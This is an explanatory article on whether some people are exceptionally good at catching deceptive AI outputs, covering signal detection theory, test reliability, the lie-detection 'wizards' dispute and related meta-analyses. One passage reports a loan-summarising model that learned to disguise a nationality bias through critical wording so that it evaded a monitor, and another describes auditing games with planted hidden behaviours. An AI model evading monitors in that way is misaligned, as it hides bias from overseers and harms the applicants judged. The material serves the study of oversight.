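# Are some people exceptionally good at catching deceptive AI outputs?

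## The question, and how to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one

Large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, sometimes mislead their readers. A model may cite a court case that never happened, leave out a fact that would have changed a reader's mind, or report that code works without having run it. AI developers and outside testers catch some of this with software, but for much of the rest they depend on human judges, some of whom are presumably better than others. It is an open question whether a few are so much better that developers should seek them out, and much of the evidence comes from older research on lie detection, forecasting and face recognition.

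People judge AI outputs in several settings. The most common is rating, in which a developer pays annotators to mark which of a model's answers are accurate or helpful, or which of two is better, and then trains the model on those ratings. Red teamers probe a model to bring out harmful or deceptive behaviour before other people encounter it. The term "auditing" is fairly new, and *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Samuel Marks and colleagues with introducing the alignment audit, a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden aims that its developers did not want. Annotators usually judge a fixed text, but red teamers and auditors also choose what to ask.

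A developer with a fixed budget for human judgment can test many candidates, keep the few with the best scores and give them the difficult material. Or it can use ordinary judges with little or no selection, have several of them assess the same output independently, and pool their answers by majority vote, averaging or a weighted rule. A developer can also pool the answers of selected judges, but the two strategies rest on different assumptions. Pooling helps only if the judges don't all make the same errors, and the arithmetic of majority votes then determines how much it helps. Selection depends on the top scorers having done well because of a lasting ability rather than luck.

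### Four tasks that look alike

A person trying to catch deceptive AI outputs might be doing any of four things. It helps to separate these before asking who is good at it, because claims about exceptional judges often switch between them.

The simplest task is spotting a false statement. A chemist who reads that a solvent is safe to heat, and knows that it isn't, has caught an error without thinking about where the sentence came from or why. This mostly takes knowledge of the subject or the patience to look things up. Someone else can also score the judgment against a clear ground truth, meaning an independently known right answer.

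Spotting an intent to mislead is a different task. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model that produces a falsehood without that purpose, for example by mistake, does not qualify. The paper distinguishes levels of deception, drawing on the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators simply by how its body looks. A dog that whines at the door, gets let out and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs based on what they think the opponent believes, and would play differently if they thought that belief had changed. Only the poker player is strategic in the paper's sense. To tell the dog's behaviour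 from the poker player's, an observer has to change the circumstances and watch what happens. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation.

Language models are hard to place on this ladder. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been deliberately concealing its bias, or it may have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, but say that only further investigation could settle it. They raise a similar doubt about models that deceive inside a fictional scenario, since the model may just be playing the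 part it was given. They conclude that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector. They have automated detectors in mind, but the same difficulty applies to human judges, because scoring their judgements of a model's intent requires knowing that intent.

One way around this is to define a deceptive AI output as one that leaves its reader with a false belief, whether or not the model intends anything. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave student annotators a similar definition, under which a response is deceptive if it leaves the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, even if each statement in it is technically true. They told the annotators not to infer intent and reminded them that an incorrect or harmful answer is not automatically deceptive. This makes labelling feasible, but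 it doesn't guarantee that the labels are reliable. The researchers also gave four AI models the same 600 responses and a single, stricter rubric, which asked for evidence of deliberate misleading. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 70% to 90%. As the researchers point out, agreement does not establish accuracy, and these responses have no ground truth to check the labels against.

The third task is recognizing that a machine made something. Experimenters know which essays or portraits came from a model and which came from a person, so they can score answers reliably. That is probably one reason there is so much research on this task. But knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a paragraph doesn't establish whether it is true, so this skill helps catch deception only when the deception is about which of them made the work.

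The last task is drawing out hidden behaviour. A model might behave well in every conversation an auditor sees and badly in some circumstance nobody has tried. *Spilling the Beans* distinguishes the classification problem (does this model have a misaligned aim?) from the elicitation problem (what is the aim?), and the second is far harder to solve. To have a ground truth to check against, researchers plant the behaviour themselves. In an auditing game, one team builds a hidden flaw or aim into a model and other teams try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing techniques. Success depends on thinking of the right question, perhaps more than on weighing the answer, so someone who is excellent at judging finished texts could be ordinary at this.

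### Hits, false alarms and bias

Suppose a judge must call each output in a set honest or deceptive. The hit rate is the share of deceptive outputs that the judge calls deceptive. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest outputs that the judge calls deceptive. Measuring skill requires both rates, since anybody can reach a hit rate of 100% by calling everything deceptive.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying the limits of the senses, turns these two rates into two other quantities. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give a short account of the idea. Each item produces some amount of evidence in the judge's mind. Deceptive items produce more of it on average than honest ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a threshold and answers "deceptive" whenever the evidence exceeds it. How far apart the two averages lie is the judge's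 discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). Where the threshold sits is the judge's response bias, or criterion, written c. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two kinds of item apart at all. A negative c means a leaning towards "deceptive", a positive one a leaning towards "honest".

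Suppose two judges each read 100 deceptive and 100 honest outputs. A suspicious judge catches 90 of the deceptive ones but also accuses 50 of the honest ones. A trusting judge catches 50 deceptive outputs and accuses 10 honest ones. Each gets 140 out of 200 right, or 70%. Their discrimination is also the same, at 1.28 (1.28 − 0 for the suspicious judge and 0 − (−1.28) for the trusting one). Their criteria differ, at −0.64 for the suspicious judge and +0.64 for the trusting one.

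Two judges with equal discrimination and equal accuracy on one set of outputs can differ widely in accuracy on another, if the share of deceptive outputs changes. Deceptive outputs are presumably a minority of what most models produce. If only 50 in 1,000 are deceptive, the suspicious judge catches 45 of them but raises 475 false alarms, and is right 52% of the time. The trusting judge catches 25, raises 95 false alarms, and is right 88% of the time. Their ability to tell honest from deceptive outputs hasn't changed, but ranking them by accuracy would put the trusting judge far ahead, while ranking them by hits would put the suspicious judge far ahead.

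Some AI models have much stronger leanings than these. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96% of AI-generated portraits but only 32% of real photographs, because it answered "AI" for most images of both kinds. Tested only on fakes, it would have looked like an excellent detector. Llama 4 Maverick leaned the other way, recognising 98.5% of the real photographs but only 9% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. The human participants had almost no leaning either way.

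Skinner and Giesbrecht study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, which people need when they read through thousands of mostly honest outputs. Detection rates in such work fall over time. Researchers have usually attributed this to declining sensitivity, but Skinner and Giesbrecht argue that the hit rate alone cannot show that. A watcher who becomes less able to tell targets from non-targets has fewer hits and more false alarms, while one who only becomes more cautious about raising the alarm has fewer of both. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, nobody can tell which has happened. The same ambiguity arises when someone ranks red teamers by the number of problems they report without counting the reports that turned out to be wrong.

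A judge who catches ten deceptive items out of ten has a hit rate of 100%, for which z has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, applies a standard correction, adding half a hit to the count and one to the number of items. Ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The correction makes extreme scores less extreme, especially when the test is short.

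### Ability and chance

None of this yet separates skill from luck. Psychologists who build tests start from a very simple model:

observed score = true ability + chance

van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, spell out what the first term means. A person's true score is the average that this person would get over endless repetitions of the test under identical circumstances. Chance is whatever is left over on a given occasion, such as a good guess or a run of items that happened to suit. No one ever observes the two parts separately, but across a large group it is possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from each. That proportion is the reliability of the test:

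reliability = variance of true ability ÷ variance of observed scores

Reliability is 1 if every difference in the scores reflects a lasting difference between people, and 0 if people are all equally able and their scores differ only by luck. It therefore depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself, so the same twenty questions can be quite reliable in a group whose abilities vary widely and nearly useless in a group whose abilities are similar.

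Reliability determines how seriously to take a high score. The formula, which goes back to the statistician Truman Kelley, is

expected true ability = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

*Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025) gives the example of someone who scores 70 on a test with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5. The best estimate of that person's true score is 60, halfway back to the mean. Luck helps to put people at the top of a list, so top scorers have had, on average, more than their share of it. They can't expect the same luck on another test, so their scores tend to fall. This is regression to the mean, and it applies to any group that researchers pick out for extreme scores, including the 29 people who became known as lie-detection "wizards".

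Reliability also rises with the length of the test, because luck tends to cancel out over many items. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long made of similar items has

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The Spearman–Brown formula is a safe guide only under certain conditions. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that when items are drawn at random from a pool, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test grows, even if the items require several different abilities. But in their simulations, short tests with such mixed items could appear more reliable than they were, which led the formula to overestimate the reliability of longer tests. This could affect a test of deceptive outputs, which may well mix fabricated facts,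 slanted summaries and concealed mistakes.

### A thousand annotators

Suppose a developer gives a 20-item test to a thousand annotators, who get 60% right on average. A few get at least 18 items (90%) right. Has the developer found some exceptional judges?

If all thousand people have the same 60% chance of getting any item right, none of them is exceptionally good. Each still has a probability of about 0.0036 of getting 18 or more out of 20 right, so we would expect about 3.6 of them to do it by luck alone.

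If people do differ, but only modestly, true ability might have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and so a variance of 9. On a 20-item test with average accuracy of 60%, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, or a variance of about 120. Reliability is therefore 9 ÷ (9 + 120), or about 0.07, and the expected ability of somebody who scored 90% is 60 + 0.07 × 30, or about 62%. If the differences are large, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of true ability is 100. The variance from chance falls slightly, to about 115, because chance affects the strongest judges' scores less. Reliability is then about 0.47, and the 90% scorer's expected ability is about 74%.

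| Standard deviation of true ability | Reliability with 20 items | Expected ability of someone who scores 90% on 20 items | Reliability with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 points | 0.07 | 62% | 0.43 |
| 10 points | 0.47 | 74% | 0.90 |

In every row, the developer sees a thousand scores, with a few people at the top scoring 90%. There are more of these high scorers when abilities vary widely (roughly twenty, compared with 3.6 when everyone is equally able), but each score looks just as impressive, so the developer can't tell from the score alone which row applies.

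Even in the bottom row, the ability is only 74%, which is 1.4 standard deviations above the average, or roughly where the top 8% of people begin. An annotator with that ability is good and perhaps worth keeping, but far less skilled than a score of 90% suggests.

An important objection to shrinking everybody's score in this way is that it underestimates truly exceptional people. van der Ark and colleagues note that Kelley's formula gives the most accurate linear prediction over a whole group, but can be badly biased for people whose true scores are extreme. In the bottom row, someone whose true ability is 90% would receive an average estimate of only 74%, because 20 items don't provide enough information to identify such a person.

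A longer test makes it easier to tell skill from luck. With 200 items, the Spearman-Brown formula raises the reliability to about 0.43 in the middle row and 0.90 in the bottom row. If everyone had the same ability, the luckiest of the thousand would score about 71%, so a score of 90% would be very unlikely to come from luck alone. In the bottom row, that score would suggest an ability of about 87%. Smaller differences in ability require a much longer test. To reach a reliability of 0.90 in the middle row, the developer would need about 2,400 items, each with a trustworthy ground truth.

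### Four tests for a claim of exceptional skill

A high score on one occasion is therefore weak evidence of skill. Claims about exceptional judges come from very different fields, but the same four tests apply to all these claims.

*Is there a usable signal?* If deceptive and honest items do not differ in anything the judge can see, no judge can do better than chance, and any high score is luck. But people can also do poorly because they fail to read a signal that is present, a distinction made in *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, more than 3,800 people saw two short answers to a question about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and had to say which was which. With GPT-5's answers they did only modestly well, with a d′ of 0.77 when asked to pick out the machine and 0.27 when asked to pick out the human. Yet a simple statistical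 model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two kinds of answer with 92.5% accuracy, so the signal was there and a better reader could in principle have used it. It is less clear whether deceptive answers carry a usable signal. In Asad and colleagues' study, annotators rated the responses they judged deceptive as sounding about as confident as the others (7.4 against 7.9 on a ten-point scale), so confidence of tone, at least, gave them little to go on.

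Testing the top scorers a second time takes little effort and screens out almost all of the lucky ones. In the example where all thousand annotators are equally skilled, we would expect 3.6 of them to reach 90% once, but only about 0.013 to do it twice in a row. The second test should take place on a different day, because attention and motivation vary from day to day and comparing two halves of a single sitting will miss much of that variation. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 250 people on memory, perception and social cognition, and found that it may take more than one session to measure a trait reliably. It also reports that published retest reliabilities for most cognitive tasks are modest, around 0.6. A deception-spotting test with that reliability would be respectable, but we would still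 expect a top scorer to fall 40% of the way back towards the average on the second test.

*Does the skill carry over to new material?* A judge can be reliably good at one set of items by knowing a trick that works only on that set. In Zhao and colleagues' first series of experiments, GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than people's. Participants relied heavily on length, which was a good cue, and achieved a d′ of 1.36 at picking out the machine. With GPT-5, the difference in length had largely disappeared, and d′ was 0.77. Different people took part in the two series, so the results don't show that any individual lost a skill, but they do show how quickly a good cue can stop working. Skill is even less certain to carry over when the new material belongs to a different one of the four tasks, as when a developer hires people who are good at recognising machine-written prose to look for concealed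 aims.

*Does the judge beat a pooled group?* Someone may pass the first three tests and still not be worth the cost of finding. A developer needs to know whether the selected judge does better than the pooled answers of several ordinary judges, on the same items and for the same money, including the cost of testing the rejected candidates. Comparing the best individual with the average one does not answer this. On the same task as Zhao and colleagues' participants, GPT-5 reached a d′ of about 2 whether it was looking for the machine's answer or the human's, so on similar material an exceptional judge has to beat the software as well as the group.

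## The 29 lie-detection "wizards"

The best-known claim that a few people are exceptionally good at spotting deception comes from two American psychologists, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman. In a 2004 chapter, *The wizards of deception detection*, they reported that they had tested some 12,000 professionals, such as police officers, lawyers and therapists, and found 29, or about one in 400, who could tell liars from truth-tellers on video with high accuracy. The number grew with further testing. A Washington Post report by Payne, *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*, gives 31 out of more than 13,000, and there were 50 by the time O'Sullivan wrote *Is Le Mot Juste?* (2013).

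Ekman and O'Sullivan began by comparing professions. In their 1991 study, described in Science News' *Deception Detection*, about 500 Secret Service agents, federal polygraph examiners, judges and others watched ten one-minute clips of nurses describing a pleasant nature film. Half of the nurses were really watching gruesome medical footage. The Secret Service agents did best. Frank, O'Sullivan and Menasco report two possible reasons in *Human Behavior and Deception Detection*. Agents train to scan crowds for behaviour that doesn't fit, and because they know that few of the death threats they investigate are genuine, they are less inclined than most police officers to presume guilt. In *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank reported high accuracy in three more groups, two from law enforcement and one of clinical psychologists, who judged videos of people lying or telling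 the truth about their opinions.

Both studies led to a dispute after the psychologist Charles Bond (2008), in *Commentary a few can catch a liar, sometimes*, published details that Ekman's articles had not mentioned. In *Scoring and reporting*, Ekman and his co-authors replied that Bond was accusing them of incompetence in one study and of suppressing data in the other, based on a "tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript they had once tried to publish. Even if the group results are correct, they don't identify any exceptional individuals. A group that averages 65% may consist of people who are all slightly better than usual, or of ordinary people and a few exceptional ones.

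### How O'Sullivan and Ekman found them

O'Sullivan and Ekman looked for individuals using three video tests, each showing ten people. In the opinion test, people give their view on an issue they feel strongly about, such as the death penalty, and some of them lie. In the crime test, they say whether they stole $50. In both tests, liars and truth-tellers could win a significant sum of money and faced a punishment if they failed. The emotion test used the nurses, who were still students. Their dean had sent a letter encouraging them to do well, and they believed that controlling their expressions mattered for their careers.

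A person counted as a wizard if they judged at least nine of the ten people correctly on the opinion test, and then at least eight of ten on one of the other two tests. After the opinion test, O'Sullivan and Ekman asked those who had scored well to raise their hands and invited only them to continue, so they relied on people's own reports of their scores. Payne therefore writes that volunteers watched "up to three" sets of videos.

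Ekman looks back on the project at age 90 in *Wizards of Lie Detection*. The first wizard he met was J.J. Newberry, who ran training for the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms and was the first person to score 90% on the test. Ekman writes that only about 5% of those who took the test did better than chance, which he offers as a sign of how rare the skill is. But someone who flips a coin for each of ten clips will get eight or more right 5.5% of the time.

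### How many wizards luck would produce

In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal asked how many wizards O'Sullivan and Ekman would have found if nobody they tested had any special ability. Let x be the probability that such a person gets at least nine right on the opinion test, y the probability of at least eight on the crime test, and z the probability of at least eight on the emotion test. The probability of qualifying as a wizard is then

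p = x(y + z − yz)

The expression in brackets is the probability of passing the crime test, the emotion test, or both. Adding y and z double-counts people who pass both, so the formula subtracts yz.

Suppose that every judge flips a coin. Ten flips can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which one gives ten right answers, ten give nine, and 45 give eight. So

x = 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.0107

y = z = 56 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.0547

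p ≈ 0.0107 × (0.0547 + 0.0547 − 0.0030) ≈ 0.00114

Among 12,000 coin-flippers, we would therefore expect 13.7 wizards. Bond and Uysal print 14.71, a small slip that makes no difference to their argument.

Coin-flipping is too low a standard, because ordinary people do slightly better than that. Bond and Uysal therefore repeated the calculation using the accuracy of student judges in earlier research, and got about 70 wizards. A small rise in average accuracy greatly increases the number of very high scores. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the probability of getting nine or more out of ten rises from 1.1% to 4.6%. A wizard needs a second high score as well, which multiplies the effect. Twelve thousand equally skilled people, each with a 60% chance of judging each clip correctly, would produce about 170 wizards.

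But O'Sullivan and Ekman found only 29 wizards among their professionals, fewer than this calculation predicts the same number of students would produce by luck. The obvious explanation is that most of the professionals never took all three tests. Bond and Uysal did not know how many did, so they worked backwards from the 29. If the people who took all three tests were a cross-section of the 12,000, luck would produce 29 wizards from 5,390 of them. If people continued only after reporting a high score on the opinion test, x no longer applies and only the bracketed part of the formula matters. Luck would then produce 29 wizards from just 114 people, or about one in four. Bond and Uysal think 114 is the more defensible figure because it fits the way O'Sullivan and Ekman invited people to continue.

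This shows that luck could account for the 29 wizards, not that it did. The figure of 114 test-takers was worked out from the 29 wizards, so it is bound to be consistent with them. Had O'Sullivan and Ekman found 15 wizards, the same reasoning would have given 59 test-takers, and luck would have explained the 15 equally well. Whether luck is enough to explain the 29 depends on how many people actually went on to the later tests. If 114 or more did, 29 wizards would be unsurprising. If only 40 did, we would expect about ten to qualify by luck, and the other 19 would need explaining. Bond and Uysal accept that there may be real wizards whom nobody has yet identified, but they argue that O'Sullivan and Ekman's evidence can't be used to tell them from lucky people.

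### The case for the wizards

O'Sullivan replied in the same journal that year, asking in her title whether expert lie detectors are "Unicorns or Tiger Woods", meaning imaginary or just very rare. She repeated much of her argument in 2013. She objects that researchers who draw conclusions about talent from averages are studying "the pack, rather than the leader". She also argues that most experiments test college students, who have little experience of serious lies, and use lies with so little at stake that the liars may give nothing away. She had made the same point in 2008 against a large review of the field.

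O'Sullivan is right that a poor average doesn't rule out a few excellent judges. But Bond and Uysal's argument is about how many top scores to expect from luck, and the pattern of the wizards' scores is a better answer to it. If the wizards were just lucky, their professions should make no difference to which tests they passed. She gives average scores for 18 police professionals and ten therapists or psychologists among them. The last row of the table shows what coin-flippers would average if they had qualified under the original rules.

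| Group | Opinion test | Crime test | Emotion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police professionals (18) | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| Therapists and psychologists (10) | 89% | 61% | 82% |
| Coin-flippers who qualified by luck | 91% | 66% | 66% |

Nobody could become a wizard without doing well on the crime test or the emotion test, and that rule alone raises the coin-flippers' average to 66% on both. So 50% is the wrong comparison, although O'Sullivan points out that the wizards' six averages all differ significantly from it. The police officers' 69% on emotion and the therapists' 61% on crime are close to 66%, so they are weak evidence of skill. Both groups scored well above 66% on the kind of lie they meet at work.

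A modest advantage shared by a whole profession could explain part of this pattern. Suppose police officers average 60% on the crime test and 50% on the emotion test. Those who qualify as wizards by luck would mostly do so through the crime test, and would average about 77% on crime and 57% on emotion. The real police wizards scored about 11 points higher on both tests.

It is also hard to explain by luck how many wizards did well on all three tests. According to Frank and colleagues, about a third were highly accurate on all of them. Another third, nearly all of them therapists, did badly on the crime test, and the rest were police officers and lawyers who did badly on the emotion test. Bond and Uysal's figures for students imply that at most about 7% of the people who qualified by luck should have passed all three tests, which is about two people out of 29 rather than nine or ten. If "about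 a third" is accurate, some of the wizards probably did have a lasting ability, though not necessarily an astonishing one. Among judges with a true accuracy of 75% on the crime and emotion tests, about a third of those who passed one would also pass the other.

Other parts of O'Sullivan's case are weaker. By 2013 she described the standard as 80% or more on at least two of the three tests, with 80 or 90% on the opinion test required for entry. The averages of 88% and 89% in the table show that some wizards scored below nine out of ten on that test, so the 50 later wizards did not all meet the standard that Bond and Uysal analysed. The lower threshold is easier to reach by chance, since a person guessing by coin flip is about five times as likely to get eight or more right as nine or more.

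O'Sullivan also writes that no college student has met the standard, although thousands have taken part. She means this as evidence that the wizards are special. But about 0.9% of people guessing at random would score 80% on at least two of the three tests, so if even 2,000 students had taken all three, about 17 should have qualified by luck. The fact that none did suggests that few students got beyond the opinion test, in which case they are not a fair comparison for the professionals.

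In interviews that took between two and four hours, O'Sullivan had each wizard watch all 30 clips again and talk through their reactions. A matched control who was not an accurate lie detector did the same. The controls tended to keep to their first impression and disregard inconsistencies even when they noticed them. The wizards typically considered several innocent explanations before settling on deception. One of them, a 26-year-old law student whom O'Sullivan calls Abigail, watched a young man deny the theft. Most people believed him because he held the interviewer's gaze and answered without hesitation. Abigail didn't, because he had said the word "money" more softly than the rest of his words.

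Such accounts are hard to interpret because the clips were the same ones that had qualified the wizards, and people who get an answer right by luck can often find a reason for it afterwards. The difference between wizards and controls is more interesting, though it doesn't show that carefully weighing alternatives caused the high scores.

Much of what the wizards noticed, such as nostril flaring, blushing on the neck and particular turns of the head, would also be of no use to someone reading a language model's output. The wizard whose method is closest to reading text is an arbitrator O'Sullivan calls Daniel, who attends mainly to language. He became suspicious of a man who said "they" should not be executed, referring to murderers, because he expected "people" or "criminals". But even Daniel was comparing the words with what he would expect from a person of that education, personality and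 social class.

### Testing the best judges again

All of the wizards' published scores come from the tests that selected them, so regression to the mean should lower their scores on a new test. The evidence on how much is mixed. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged two sets of videos a week apart. Students who did well the first time tended to do well again when the videos showed children answering yes-or-no questions about a misdeed. Their two scores were not significantly correlated when the videos showed adults giving true or made-up accounts, which is closer to the wizard tests. The psychologist Aldert Vrij, who gave police officers repeated tests, told Science News that in his early results nobody was consistently good or consistently bad, and that "nobody is 80 percent overall."

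The best evidence in favour of exceptional lie detectors comes from a 2008 study by Gary Bond, who is not the Bond cited earlier. Students and law-enforcement staff judged true and false videotaped statements by paroled felons. Bond then retested two people who had scored over 80%, both correctional officers with the US Bureau of Indian Affairs. They took a battery of four tests each time and scored 90% in the second round. They were also very good at telling true statements from false ones and showed no bias towards answering "honest" or "deceptive".

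Only the people Gary Bond retested could have been lucky twice, no matter how many he screened. Even on a retest of just 20 statements, someone guessing at random would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts. So these two officers very likely could tell true statements from false ones on this material.

Two people are too few to show how common such ability is, or how far it extends. Both officers worked with prisoners and all the speakers were felons, so the officers may have relied on their knowledge of that group, much as O'Sullivan's police officers did best with theft. There is also no obvious common method for others to learn. Gary Bond tracked the officers' eye movements and found that they made fast decisions from nonverbal cues, whereas Frank and colleagues describe the wizards as more cautious than their controls about reaching a verdict. Ekman believes that a week's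 training could turn most people into wizards, but he gives no results to support this and regrets that the research "remain[s] unfinished".

Charles Bond and Uysal's criticisms imply that, to identify a real wizard, researchers should score the answers themselves instead of asking for a show of hands, and record how many people start and finish each test. They should then retest the top scorers on new liars and truth-tellers, and count only the new scores.

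The tests would also have to be longer. If 12,000 people each have a 58% chance of judging a clip correctly, about 35 will score at least 80% on a 40-clip test by luck. If those 35 took a second test of the same length, there would be about a one in ten chance that any of them would score at least 80% again. At a minute per clip, anyone who took both tests would spend 80 minutes on them.

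## How much people differ at detecting lies

Researchers can also measure how much the ability to detect lies varies among everyone tested, without trying to identify the best judges. If it varies a lot, excellent judges must exist, even if nobody has found them yet, but if it barely varies, almost everyone with a top score was lucky.

Most of the data come from experiments in which people lie or tell the truth and strangers with no training or equipment judge whether they are lying. Usually the statements are taped and half are lies. The meta-analysis *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people. Their mean d′ was 0.24, less than a third of what Zhao and colleagues' participants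 achieved when picking out GPT-5's answers.

Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. Judges who only read a transcript did about as well as those who could also see and hear the speaker, so the face and voice seem to have added little to the words.

### Taking luck out of the spread

Some people could be very good at detecting lies even though average accuracy is 54%. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) examined how much scores varied among 19,801 people, using 247 samples of judges from 142 documents. The standard deviation was 12.78 percentage points, but much of that spread could be luck because most of the tests were short.

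To estimate how much, Bond and DePaulo used the fact that luck's contribution to the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of judgments each person makes. They fitted a straight line to the samples:

observed standard deviation = a + b ÷ √n

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving a, which estimates the standard deviation across people on an endless test. The fit gave a = 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.47) and b = 45.75. For a test with 16 judgments, the line predicts a standard deviation of 12.2 points, of which 11.4 come from the second term.

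If ability follows a normal curve with that spread, a person better than 999 out of 1,000 others would be right about 56.5% of the time. The reliability of a typical test would be 0.80² ÷ 12.78², or about 0.004, so somebody who scored 80% would have an expected ability of 54.1%. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) quote a reliability of 0.13 from Bond and DePaulo. That figure doesn't fit the variances, which are the safer guide, but even with a reliability of 0.13, the person who scored 80% would have an expected ability of only about 57%.

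Bond and DePaulo also found that the best score in each sample averaged 75.70%, slightly below the 76.44% expected from luck alone. The 75.70% is an average across many samples, and some people scored higher, although Science News' *Lie defectives* describes about 75% as the highest score any individual achieved.

The same correction for luck left much more variation in other things:

| What varies | Corrected standard deviation |
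|---|---|
| How accurate a judge is | 0.80 points |
| How often a judge answers "honest" (credulity) | 5.13 points |
| How often judges are right about a speaker (detectability) | 5.49 points |
| How often judges believe a speaker (credibility) | 11.58 points |

Credulity is a form of response bias. A judge one standard deviation above the average in credulity will believe about 10 percentage points more of the speakers than a judge one standard deviation below it.

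Speakers differ in credibility even more than judges differ from one another. Bond told Science News that "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge." In the 2006 averages, judges believed about 53% of lies and 61% of truths. A liar one standard deviation above average in credibility would convince about 64% of judges, while an honest person one standard deviation below average would convince 50%.

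### Could good judges have escaped notice?

The psychologists' method was new, and two comments on it appeared in the same issue of the journal, along with a reply from Bond and DePaulo. Pigott and Wu (2008), in *Methodological issues in meta-analyzing standard deviations*, took issue with the statistics. Simple arithmetic gives one reason to suspect that 0.80 is too low. If luck is unrelated to ability, the variances of the two add up, but their standard deviations do not:

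observed variance = variance of true ability + (variance of a single judgment ÷ n)

This formula produces a curve that flattens as tests get longer when the standard deviation is graphed against 1/√n. A straight line fitted to tests of ordinary length doesn't capture the flattening, so it meets the vertical axis too low. Suppose true ability has a standard deviation of 3 points and studies ask each person for between 8 and 60 judgments. A straight line through their results would meet the axis at about 0.8, which is what Bond and DePaulo found.

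Comparing top scores wouldn't reveal the error, because a true standard deviation of 3 points would raise the best score in a typical sample by only about half a point. A standard deviation of 10 points would raise it by about six, which would have been easy to notice. The data are therefore strong evidence against large differences between people on these tests, but they can't distinguish a standard deviation of 0.8 points from one of 3. Even if it were 3 points, a person better than 999 out of 1,000 others would be right only about 63% of the time.

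A small standard deviation is also compatible with a few outstanding people, if they are rare enough. Suppose that one person in 400, the rate O'Sullivan and Ekman reported for their 29 wizards, has a true accuracy of 80%, and everybody else has 54%. The standard deviation of ability is then only 1.3 points, which is inside Bond and DePaulo's confidence interval. The samples averaged about 80 judges, so roughly one in five would contain such a person, and the average best score would rise by about one point. The best scores were slightly lower than expected from luck alone, which is weak evidence against wizards at that rate. The two correctional officers whom Gary Bond retested could both be as good as they seemed without noticeably changing these figures.

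O'Sullivan's comment repeated an objection she had made to Charles Bond before, that students judging trivial lies are the wrong people to study. She told Science News that there are significant differences "if you pick your subjects appropriately." But a substantial minority of the studies used people with professional experience, and those people showed no advantage. The 2006 meta-analysis includes a closer comparison, based on 20 cases in which experts and non-experts judged the same statements. The experts, who included police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference well within the range of chance. Across all studies the experts scored about a point higher, but most of that advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies. Experts tended to be more sceptical, but a developer shouldn't expect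 a job title to identify the best judges.

The objection about trivial lies is harder to settle. In 42 experimental comparisons, judges did somewhat better, by 0.17 standard deviations, when speakers had a reason to want to be believed. That supports O'Sullivan, but comparisons between studies showed no such advantage. Having something at stake also made speakers look less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest person who is afraid of not being believed can look like a liar. Across studies, judges believed 57% of statements by unmotivated speakers and 53% of those by motivated ones.

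In reply to the 2008 results, O'Sullivan described a new study in which experienced police officers spotted real crime suspects' lies far more often than they spotted students' low-stakes lies. If that result is right, the suspects' lies were probably easier to spot. To show that the officers were unusually good at spotting them, she would also need to test people with no police experience on the same suspects.

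### How much there was to see

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tried to work out whether people do badly because they look for the wrong signs or because the right ones are so faint. They used the lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats a judgment as passing through a set of visible cues, such as how detailed a story is. It splits accuracy into three parts:

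accuracy = strength of the cues × predictability of the judge × match between them

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

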